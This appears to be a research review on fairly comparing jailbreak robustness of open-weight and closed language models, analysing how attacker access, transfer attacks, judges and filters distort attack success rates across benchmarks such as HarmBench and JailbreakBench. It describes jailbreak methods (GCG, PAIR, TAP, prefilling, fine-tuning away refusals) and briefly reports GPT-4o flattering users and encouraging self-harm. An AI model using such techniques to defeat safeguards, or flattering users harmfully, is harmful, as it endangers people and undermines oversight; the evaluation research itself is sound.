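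Access can also matter less than who is attacking. Nasr and colleagues held a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their automated search on 29 shared scenarios. The participants could watch the agent work but didn't know which defences were in place. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of this advantage came from the participants' many independent attempts, since the search had only one run per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

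## Does unequal access change which model ranks as more robust?

Unequal access changes which model ranks as more robust, but only for some pairs of models. HarmBench's results table gives each attack's success rate on each model, so a reader can recompute the rankings with and without the eight columns that are blank for closed models. Most pairs keep their order, but where it changes, unequal access had made the open-weight model look worse in some cases and better in others. The models all date from 2023 or early 2024, so these results don't show how current models rank.

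### What makes two success rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if both of two conditions hold. The estimands (the quantities the ASRs are meant to measure) must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. Adding patients would not make the two figures comparable, because they measure survival over different periods.

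Chouldechova and colleagues find the same mistake in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which samples replies under many different settings, scored 89%, and GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation's score used a reply chosen from 392 per request, while GCG's used a single reply. To show how much the number of replies matters, they sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies very random. The judge counted at least one reply as a successful jailbreak for 83% of the requests.

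In their framework, the threat model specifies, among other things, whether the attack is direct or transferred. Suppose an evaluator attacks an open-weight model $o$ directly, but attacks a closed model $c$ with prompts built on a surrogate $r$. If $\tau_m(P)$ is the prompt that an attack makes from request $P$ when optimised on model $m$, the two estimands are

$$\alpha_o=\Pr\big[o(\tau_o(P))\text{ complies}\big],\qquad \alpha_c=\Pr\big[c(\tau_r(P))\text{ complies}\big]$$

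The two attack success rates come from different target models and from prompts built on different models, so the gap between them is not enough to show a difference in safety training.

Chouldechova and colleagues leave aside attacks that rely on a model's weights because they say these attacks need a different set-up. But a finished GCG suffix is only text, and they use GCG as an example, so their reasoning seems to apply to it too.

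Using transfer attacks on both models makes the estimands nominally comparable, since both are success rates for prompts built on the surrogate model $r$. The comparison may still be a poor measure of relative robustness if $r$ resembles one target more than the other.

Access can also undermine the second condition, because the measured ASR may be much further below the best possible attack's ASR on one model than on another. GCG's result on R2D2 is an extreme case.

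Equal access doesn't guarantee a valid measurement either, because the choice of judge alone can change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results for one jailbreak on two closed models from 2024. A rule-based judge put the jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude 3 Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge put it at 64% and 36%.

Requests that aren't clearly harmful can also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of its ten prompts on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that answers such questions gets a higher ASR without being any less safe.

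### Splitting a gap in two

When the results include every attack on every model it was run on, simple arithmetic can separate part of the effect of access. Suppose the evaluator ran a set of attacks $A$ on the open-weight model $o$ and a smaller set $B$, all of them also in $A$, on the closed model $c$. Let $S(m,X)$ be the score of model $m$ on the attacks in $X$, which could be its mean ASR or its highest. Then

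$$S(o,A)-S(c,B)=\underbrace{S(o,A)-S(o,B)}_{\text{access term}}+\underbrace{S(o,B)-S(c,B)}_{\text{equal-access term}}$$

The access term is how much the open-weight model's score changes because it faced extra attacks. The equal-access term compares the two models on the attacks both faced.

In the invented example of one model released under two names, with ASRs of 40% and 10%, the transferred prompts would also have worked 10% of the time on the downloaded copy, so the access term would be 30 points and the equal-access term zero.

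The sign of the access term depends on how the evaluator summarises the attacks. If $S$ is the highest ASR, extra attacks can raise it or leave it alone but never lower it, so unequal access can only count against the open-weight model. If $S$ is the mean, extra attacks can move it either way. With $n_B$ shared attacks averaging $M_B$ on the open-weight model and $n_E$ extra attacks averaging $M_E$, the access term is

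$$\frac{n_E}{n_B+n_E}\,(M_E-M_B)$$

so the open-weight model benefits from the extra attacks whenever they work less well on it than the shared ones.

### R2D2 against GPT-4 Turbo

R2D2 had a mean ASR of 18.9% across all 16 columns of the HarmBench table, counting unaltered requests as one of them. GPT-4 Turbo, in its November 2023 version, averaged 23.4% across the eight columns it has. R2D2 therefore looks more robust by 4.5 points. On the shared columns, however, it does worse:

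| Shared column | R2D2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG suffixes built on other models | 0.0% | 22.3% |
| Prompts written by a language model without feedback | 7.2% | 13.9% |
| PAIR | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| TAP | 60.8% | 36.4% |
| TAP prompts built on GPT-4 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Human-written templates | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| No attack | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| **Mean** | **27.8%** | **23.4%** |

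The access term is −8.9 points and the equal-access term is +4.4. R2D2's mean was low because the eight extra attacks averaged only 9.9% on it, and the six that use gradients each reached 5.5% or less. Mazeika and colleagues had trained R2D2 to resist GCG, and the other five gradient attacks have much the same objective, so they mostly measure resistance that R2D2 was trained to have.

Including the gradient attacks lowered R2D2's score without making the model any safer. Adding ten more attacks of the same kind would lower it further. Whether unaltered requests count as an attack matters much less. Without them, R2D2 averages 19.2% over 15 attacks and 29.7% over the seven shared ones, compared with 25.4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

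### Llama 2 70B against GPT-4 Turbo

The reverse happens when the score is the highest attack success rate, for example on HarmBench's 100 contextual requests. These come with background material, such as a profile of the person a manipulative email should target. Mazeika and colleagues included them because search engines are little help with such specific tasks.

The most successful attack on Llama 2 70B was GCG, with a success rate of 68.0%. On GPT-4 Turbo it was TAP with prompts built on GPT-4, at 64.6%. Judged by these worst results, Llama 2 looks slightly more vulnerable, but with 100 requests a gap of 3.4 points could easily be chance.

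GCG can't run directly on GPT-4 Turbo. Among the attacks that both models faced, the highest ASR on Llama 2 70B was 50.1%, from GCG suffixes built on other models. The access term is therefore +17.9 points and the equal-access term is −14.5 points. On these shared attacks, Llama 2 70B was harder to break than GPT-4 Turbo, by a margin that is less easily explained by chance.

Llama 2 70B also changes places with two other closed models on these requests. Its 68.0% is higher than the worst results for the November version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (67.7%) and Gemini Pro (55.6%), but its 50.1% is lower than both. Filters in Google's interface may also have lowered Gemini Pro's figure.

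### Shared attacks can still be unequal

An attacker can have more information about one model than another even when both receive the same prompts. Two of HarmBench's shared columns report transfer attacks. The researchers optimized the GCG suffixes on Llama 2 and Vicuna models, and built the transferred TAP prompts using GPT-4 as both the target and the judge.

The highest shared scores for Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo came from attacks prepared on closely related models. The attacks on Llama 2 70B used suffixes built on smaller Llama 2 models, and those on GPT-4 Turbo used prompts built on GPT-4. Across all requests, the GPT-4 prompts scored 58.5% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 36.4% for TAP run directly on it. The similarity between the two models may explain some of this gap. Another likely reason is that direct TAP used Mixtral 8x7B as its judge, not GPT-4.

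R2D2 and GPT-4 Turbo were less evenly matched in this respect, because GPT-4 is related to GPT-4 Turbo, but none of the surrogates is closely related to R2D2, which comes from Mistral 7B.

Leaving out both transfer columns changes the figures considerably:

| Open-weight model compared with GPT-4 Turbo | Its score on all its attacks | Its score on shared attacks | GPT-4 Turbo's score | Observed gap | Access term | Equal-access term |
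|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R2D2, mean ASR, all requests | 18.9% | 27.8% | 23.4% | −4.5 | −8.9 | +4.4 |
| The same, without transfer attacks | 17.7% | 28.0% | 17.7% | 0.0 | −10.3 | +10.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, highest ASR, contextual requests | 68.0% | 50.1% | 64.6% | +3.4 | +17.9 | −14.5 |
| The same, without transfer attacks | 68.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% | +17.5 | +32.0 | −14.5 |

(A positive gap means that the open-weight model looks more vulnerable.)

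R2D2 and GPT-4 Turbo now tie on the results available for each, but R2D2 is ten points worse on the attacks they share. This equal-access gap has more than doubled, even though both models had faced the removed attacks. The equal-access gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo stays at −14.5 points, but only because both models' scores happened to fall by 14.1 points. Their observed gap grows from a near tie to a clear but misleading lead for GPT-4 Turbo.

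Besides safety training, the equal-access term depends on which shared attacks the researchers chose, how closely their surrogate models resembled each target, and any filters in a closed interface.

It also describes only one level of access. OpenAI, or someone it trusted with the weights, could instead give the attacker GPT-4 Turbo's weights and fill in all 16 columns for both models. R2D2 would then have the lower mean if the eight missing attacks averaged more than 14.4% on GPT-4 Turbo. They might well do so, since GCG suffixes built on other models reached 22.3%. R2D2 could thus be more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo to an attacker who only sends text, but less vulnerable to one who runs this collection of white-box attacks.

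### How often the order changes

Two striking examples don't show that the problem is common. The HarmBench table has 21 open-weight and eight closed models with results for text requests, which makes 168 pairs. For each pair, one can compare the order on all the results available with the order on shared attacks alone. The number of pairs that change places is small:

| Score used to rank the models, all requests | Reversals, all shared attacks | Reversals, without transfer attacks |
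|---|---:|---:|
| Mean ASR | 2 | 6 |
| Highest ASR | 6 | 2 |

(These counts leave out two pairs that tie on one of the two measures.)

Both reversals in mean ASR involve R2D2, which changes places with Gemini Pro and with GPT-4 Turbo. Of the six reversals in highest ASR, five involve the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose highest ASR was 62.3%. Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen 14B, Koala 13B and Orca 2 7B all looked more vulnerable than this version across all attacks, but slightly less vulnerable across the shared attacks. Most of these leads are under four percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

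So few pairs reverse for two reasons. First, the access term on mean ASR was modest for almost every model. Among the 19 open-weight models with results in all 16 columns, it ranged from −8.9 points for R2D2 to +6.0 for Koala 13B and was positive for 15. Second, most gaps between models were large. The three Claude models averaged between 2.0% and 5.5%, while most open-weight models averaged over 30%, so no plausible access term could have changed their order. Only 12 of the 168 pairs were within five points of each other on mean ASR, and two of those 12 reversed.

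The low count therefore depends heavily on which models HarmBench includes. Many of its open-weight models had little or no specific safety training. Among models with similar training, more pairs would be close in robustness, and unequal access would be more likely to change their order.

Mazeika and colleagues avoid much of the problem in their own ranking because their chart of the most robust models includes only open-weight ones. But in the text they say that R2D2 has the third-lowest average ASR "of all models", after Llama 2 7B and 13B. The row averages from their table don't quite support this. Llama 2 70B averages 10.4%, well below R2D2's 18.9%, and all three Claude models are lower still. Among all 29 models, R2D2 ranks seventh when each model is averaged over all its available results, and ninth when the averages use only the columns the models share.

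Even among open-weight models, the attacks aren't fully equal, because the means for Qwen 72B and Mixtral 8x7B cover only ten columns. The same split works for these gaps, though they're probably due to the amount of computing required rather than to access.

### JailbreakBench and the same attack by two routes

HarmBench puts direct and transferred GCG in separate columns, but *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports them under one name. Chao and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 100 harmful requests. They ran GCG directly on the open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and tested the closed GPT models with the suffixes they had found on Vicuna.

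GCG succeeded on 3% of requests with Llama 2 and 4% with GPT-4, but the two models were tested differently, so the similar figures don't show that they were about equally robust to it. On Llama 2, GCG ran 500 steps of search using the model's own gradients and still nearly always failed. GPT-4 was tested only with suffixes made for a much weaker model. These also nearly always failed, but that reveals little about what a search on GPT-4 itself would have found.

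Another attack in the same benchmark suggests that both figures greatly understate the models' vulnerability. The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses the target's log-probabilities, succeeded on 90% of requests with Llama 2 and 78% with GPT-4. An attack that fails on nearly every request, as GCG did here, can't show which model is more robust, even when access is equal.

Differences between studies can also be larger than the effect of access. Direct GCG on Llama 2 7B succeeded 32.5% of the time in HarmBench, about ten times as often as in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues think JailbreakBench's figures are lower mainly because its requests are harder and its judge is stricter. Comparing an open-weight model's score from one benchmark with a closed model's score from the other would mix this difference with the difference in access.

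Results for closed models can also go out of date because developers can patch those models, whereas they can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. After the team released its jailbreak prompts, GCG's success rate on the OpenAI models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. A ranking that mixes old results for one kind of model with new results for the other would therefore tend to favour the closed models.

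JailbreakBench asks people who submit an attack to label it as black-box, white-box or transfer, and visitors to its website can filter results by threat model. The labels make it easier to spot unequal access, although none of the three quite fits an attack guided by log-probabilities.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a model with and without a defence. Chao and colleagues tested several defences by resending the prompts that had broken the undefended models, which were not designed to get past the defences. They acknowledge that attacks adapted to the defences might succeed more often, so part of each defence's apparent benefit may come from the lack of adapted attacks.

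### A closed model tested by its own developers

Unequal testing can also arise when researchers copy a closed model's results from its developers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Three were open-weight, and the fourth, CYGNET, was available only through the interface of the company Gray Swan. The researchers ran six automated attacks on each open-weight model and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. For CYGNET, they quoted the developers' paper, which had results for only three of the six attacks.

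Experienced human testers then attacked all four models through a chat interface, over several turns. They could not see token probabilities or prefill replies on any model, so they had nearly the same access to all four.

| Model | Weights available | Automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| RR | Yes | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Yes | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | Yes | 68.3% | 87.9% |
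| CYGNET | No | 0.0% (developers' results) | 70.4% |

CYGNET looks the most robust in the automated tests, but the human testers broke it much more often than RR. With 240 requests per model, a gap of almost 19 points is too large to be sampling error. The order of the three open-weight models is the same in both columns.

CYGNET's developers had its weights and ran GCG and other white-box attacks on it, so a lack of access does not explain its score of zero. They also reported an attack on the model's input embeddings that succeeded 7.9% of the time, which Li and colleagues left out because an ordinary user could not run it. The automated attacks on CYGNET were therefore run with as much access as those on the open-weight models, but outsiders could not repeat them or try to strengthen them.

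Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing CYGNET's automated and human results, partly because the developers may have used a different system prompt. Human attackers may also exploit weaknesses that automated attacks miss, regardless of who runs the automated attacks. Each model had at least six testers, but they were not always the same people and may have differed in skill. The reversal is real, but unequal access is only one possible explanation, and probably not the main one.

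One detail of the study does isolate the effect of the interface. CYGNET has a mechanism that detects harmful content, which ended the conversation on the company's chat page but let it continue through the API. The 70.4% figure counts only successes from before the mechanism fired. Counting later successes as well raises the ASR to 77.5%. The model and the testers are the same for both figures, so the seven-point difference comes entirely from what the interface allowed.

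### Reversals among attacks but not among models

All the models in HarmBench and JailbreakBench are now old. The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues includes one newer model, Qwen3-8B from 2025, alongside Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The study shows how stable rankings are when other parts of the method change, but it doesn't test the effect of unequal access because all three models are open-weight.

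The ranking of attacks was very unstable. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded 32% of the time with one. When the researchers allowed both methods at most five replies per request, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewording fell to 16%. The change also reduced how many separate searches the rewording method could run, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

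The ranking of models did not change. Averaging the results of the eight attacks gives the same order under all three judges:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Language model with a scoring guide | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

Averages over several attacks seem steadier than results from a single attack. When the fine-tuned classifier scored the responses, PAIR succeeded most often on Llama 2 (60%) and least often on Qwen3 (34%). When the language model scored them, DeepInception succeeded most often on Qwen3 (50%), compared with 32% on Vicuna. An evaluator who could run only one attack on a closed model might therefore get almost any ranking of the models.

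These figures also allow a rough simulation of unequal access. Of the eight attacks, only GCG and AutoDAN need gradients or token probabilities, so treating one of the three models as closed means leaving out its results for those two. Under keyword matching and the language model judge, the models rank in the same order whichever one is treated as closed. Under the fine-tuned classifier, treating Llama 2 as closed raises its mean from 14.8% to 19.0%, because GCG and AutoDAN almost never worked on it. Llama 2 then looks more vulnerable than Qwen3, whose mean is 17.8%. With 50 requests per attack, a reversal that small could be chance.

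## Is attacker access a distortion, or part of a model's real security?

When evaluators compare training methods by how robust they make a model's refusals, unequal access is a confound, and they have to hold it equal. But access is part of a released model's real security, so it belongs in a comparison of which model is easier to misuse. Anyone can run white-box attacks on a model whose weights are published.

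Chouldechova and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to show the danger of mixing up such questions. An evaluator could define an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", count every such reply correctly, and learn nothing about safety. An attack success rate (ASR) can likewise be accurate but still be the wrong figure for the decision at hand.

### Comparing training methods

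Suppose a researcher gives two copies of the same starting model different safety training, producing models $m_1$ and $m_2$, and wants to estimate $V_C(m_1)-V_C(m_2)$, the difference in their vulnerability to attackers with the same access $C$. Estimating this difference at more than one level of access is useful because training can help much more at one level than at another, as it did with R2D2.

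*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Its training method builds on earlier findings that refusals depend heavily on a small share of a model's neurons, which someone with the weights can find and disable. The method gradually switches off the neurons that matter most for refusing and trains the model to refuse without them, which should spread refusal over more of the network.

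The researchers tested four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, using white-box attacks that disable parts of the network and black-box jailbreaks that change only the prompt. The new training made both kinds of attack less successful, by up to about 90%. Differences in access can't explain this, because the researchers attacked the original and retrained models in the same ways. But they didn't test attacks that retrain the model, so the results don't show that its weights would be safe to publish.

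### Comparing released models

People who want to misuse a model will use whatever access they can get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends different standards for open-weight and closed models. (The framework comes from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.) It would assess a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of its weights. The same capability could then be acceptable in a closed model and too dangerous in an open-weight one.

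Their main reason is that a developer who publishes weights can't choose who gets them. The recipients include ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks, as well as professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares models in roughly the form in which the public can get them. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It tested closed American models through their interfaces, with the filters that ordinary users face. For malicious requests about cyberattacks, it picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model.

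These were all text prompts, so no model faced a gradient attack. The filters would still confound a comparison of refusal training. But a comparison of how easy the models are to misuse should include the filters' effect, because customers of a closed model usually can't switch them off, while someone running GLM-5.2 doesn't have to install any.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. CAISI calls these results a lower bound because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

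### Removing refusals by changing the model

The main objection to using white-box jailbreaks to measure an open-weight model's risk is that they may be too weak. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, or suppress its refusals internally, and then make harmful requests in plain language without an optimised prompt.

Let $\mathcal{M}(m)$ be all the versions of model $m$ that an attacker could make within some budget, including $m$ itself. The greatest exposure from publishing the weights is then

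$$W(m)=\max_{m'\in\mathcal{M}(m)}V_{\text{white}}(m'),$$

which is at least as high as $V_{\text{white}}(m)$, the figure that white-box prompt attacks try to estimate.

The difference can be large. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, that had been through training meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and six attacks that alter the model's weights or internal states. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, on which guessing would score about 25%:

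| Training method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that alters the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompt attacks, even with access to gradients, would have rated RR and TAR about equally secure. Once attackers could alter the models, RR scored 66% and TAR 36%. TAR's greater resistance came with a major drawback, since the model often struggled to write fluently. White-box prompt attacks can therefore also rank open-weight models misleadingly, even when evaluators have equal access to each model.

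The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It also did at least as well on 60 of them as a separate attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. These tests measured whether attacks could recover knowledge, not whether they could stop a model from refusing requests. In a smaller jailbreak experiment on nine models, retraining again tended to do better than prompts.

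Developers can make refusals harder to remove, but probably not impossible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the time and money an attacker needs. They add that even for the most resistant models, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars.

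Most users would not have to do this themselves. According to the same researchers, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can publish such a version for ordinary users to download, but they expect the largest models to be harder to misuse in this way, because retraining and running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

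If $W(m)$ is close to 100% for every open-weight model, the ASR no longer helps to tell them apart. The important differences are then how much harm each model could help with once it complies and how many resources an attacker needs to make it comply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessments that include malicious retraining, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

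Closed models aren't completely safe from retraining either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through a fine-tuning interface, and argues that restricting open weights leaves this weakness in place. However, a provider can screen the training data, limit what customers change, or withdraw the service. Google, for example, restricted its fine-tuning controls in 2025.

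### What white-box prompt attacks are still good for

White-box prompt attacks help to estimate how badly a model could behave in response to text that nobody has tried yet. A closed model's developer can run them privately and may find weaknesses before outsiders do. Attacks that alter the model can also improve the estimate. When Che and colleagues used the results of some prompt attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when they added attacks that alter the model as predictors.

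White-box prompts also matter when a company hosts an open-weight model and lets customers send only text. Customers can't retrain the host's copy or disable parts of it, but an attacker can download the same model, optimise a prompt on it, and send that prompt to the host. Because the downloaded model is nearly identical to the hosted one, this transfer attack should lose much less strength than it would against an unrelated closed model.

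An attacker who only wants harmful text would have little reason to attack a hosted open-weight model, since they could remove the refusals from their own copy. Someone might still attack the hosted model if they can't afford the hardware to run a copy, or if the hosted model has something their copy lacks, such as access to a company's customer records.

The host's choices can matter as much as the model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, report that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of its reply, a technique called prefilling, it complied with up to 99.4%. Anyone running the model themselves can do this. Through a hosted interface, the attack's success depends on whether the host allows prefilling and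 whether it filters the replies.

Hosts can also differ from one another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at 29 providers in late 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, two closely related open-weight models. They note that providers may add different safety filters or store the weights less precisely to save memory. They measured things like price and speed, not jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much ASR would vary between hosts. CAISI likewise warns that its GLM-5.2 results, especially those on safeguards, might not hold on Z.ai's own interface or on other companies' services.

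### Hidden weights as protection

Keeping weights private is a real protection. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, prompts transferred to Llama 3 8B worked far less often than prompts built using Llama itself. Private weights also prevent outsiders from disabling refusals directly.

But a developer permanently loses this protection if the weights leak or it publishes them. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, other customers then got access through an interface, and the company published the weights last. A jailbreak test of the closed model during the interface stage would greatly understate the risk after the weights came out.

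Hiding weights inside a product may not work for long either. Some companies put a model on customers' devices and scramble its weights so that nobody can copy it. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), researchers unscrambled the weights well enough that their attack performed 1.45 times as well as one with only black-box access, compared with 1.46 times when it used the true weights. Their attack was meant to copy the models' abilities rather than jailbreak them, but an attacker could use an accurate copy to build jailbreaks.

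Attackers can also find better surrogates, particularly when a company makes its private model by fine-tuning a public one. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with public models from 2023 and 2024. They fine-tuned each model on five ordinary tasks, such as coding and maths, and treated the results as private. Their attack, PGP, also makes some fine-tuned versions of its own. It learns which internal features of a prompt predict that it will work on the other versions as well as on the public model, then searches for prompts with those features. The table gives average success rates on the private models:

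| Public model | GCG with the private weights | GCG with only the public weights | PGP with only the public weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |

With GCG, hiding the fine-tuned weights cut the success rate by about half or more. PGP more than made up for this without querying the private models during its search. The private weights may still have been useful to an attacker, because PGP is a better method than GCG here and someone with those weights could have used it too. But a company that had tested its model only against GCG prompts built on the public version would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

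A closed model that its developer trained from scratch has no public version to exploit. Chang and colleagues conclude that even a new training run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, which suggests that knowing a developer's training data is less useful to an attacker than having the weights. Knowing the data may still help considerably, since the best prompts in their tests worked nearly as well on a model from another run.

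Even if attackers can find good prompts for a closed model, its provider can also monitor use, fix weaknesses and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

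An ordinary ASR doesn't measure most of this. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each try was almost certain to succeed within a few hundred tries. If the provider closes the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to 18%, although the model is the same. Attackers can open new accounts, so the benefit would be smaller in practice. Nobody can impose such a limit on someone running their own copy.

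### One open-weight model and one closed model

Suppose a company hosts an open-weight model behind a text-only interface, and another company offers a closed model in the same way. Both add filters. An evaluator with unusually good access, including to the closed model's weights, gets these success rates (all invented):

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Query-only attacks through the interface | 12% | 15% |
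| Best attack available to outsiders through the interface | 35% | 18% |
| Query-only attacks on the model without filters | 30% | 20% |
| White-box prompt attacks on the model without filters | 65% | 70% |
| Plain requests after removing refusals | 98% | 98% |

A business choosing a supplier for its customer service chatbot should compare 35% with 18%, because it cares about harm done through the service it buys. That harm depends on the service's filters and on all the prompts that outsiders could prepare elsewhere. For the open-weight model, these include prompts optimised on a downloaded copy. If the business compared only the query-only results, 12% and 15%, it might choose the more vulnerable service. It should also test the particular host it plans to use.

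A researcher studying safety training should leave out the filters and compare the models at the same level of access. Query-only attacks succeed less often against the closed model's refusals than the open model's (20% versus 30%), but white-box prompts succeed slightly more often (70% versus 65%), so neither model is more robust to both. Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training, because the two models probably also differ in size and training data. To isolate it, the researcher would need two versions of the same starting model.

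A regulator worried about misuse by the general public should compare the open-weight model's 98% with the closed model's 18%, because anyone can remove the open-weight model's refusals, but only the developer can remove the closed model's. The 18% holds only if the closed model's weights stay private. If there is a 5% chance that they become public during the period the regulator cares about, the closed model's expected success rate at the end of that period is 0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 98% = 22%.

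The regulator would also need to know what the open-weight model can do. A 98% success rate matters little if the model gives poor answers to dangerous questions, or if people can already get equally good answers from other downloadable models.

Published comparisons often put white-box results for an open-weight model beside query-only results for a closed one. In this example, that would mean comparing 65% with 15%. The 50-point gap is nearly three times the 17-point gap that matters to the business, and much smaller than the 80-point gap that matters to the regulator. A researcher who used it to judge which model's refusals better withstand white-box prompts would pick the wrong model.

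## How can models be compared at equal access, and what do such comparisons find?

Testers can equalise access by attacking every model through text alone, even those whose weights they could download. They can also send every model the same finished prompts, allow the same number of queries, or agree on one strong attack. When researchers have run the same text-only attacks on open-weight and closed models, the newer closed models have usually resisted them better. Filters around the closed models could explain much of that lead.

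### Sending only text

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can send one prompt and read one reply, but can't see the model's weights, probabilities or system prompt. The researchers sent eight models the same 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as violent crime and privacy, first in plain form and then disguised with published jailbreak methods. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones.

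They call this rise of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. If $U$ is the share of unsafe replies,

$$\text{resilience gap}=U_{\text{attack}}-U_{\text{plain}}$$

Subtracting the rate of unsafe replies to plain requests from the rate under jailbreaks separates the jailbreaks' effect from a model's readiness to answer harmful requests without them. The gap has to be read alongside both rates, because a model that gave unsafe replies 60% of the time with and without jailbreaks would have a gap of zero.

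The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 3.3 points. For Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 the gap was negative, meaning the disguised requests got fewer unsafe replies than the plain ones. These models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. They may also have failed to understand some of the disguised requests, because a model has to decode an encoded request before it can comply with it. The same text can therefore be a weaker test of one model's refusals than of another's.

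A mild set of attacks can greatly overstate a model's robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's negative gap makes it look almost immune to jailbreaks, but *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every high-risk area tested, including weapons and cyberattacks. One human-written jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked without changes. The two studies used different requests and judges, but both sets of attackers needed only text.

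The MLCommons attacks also suited some targets better than others. The team chose each attack's settings by trying them on three models, and one of these, Qwen2.5 7B, was also among the eight models in the final comparison. One attack also used a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to write its prompts. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made Qwen look worse.

Their automated judge is a bigger problem. On a sample that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark and the true share of unsafe replies were $p$, the judge would report

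$$0.836\,p+0.379\,(1-p)$$

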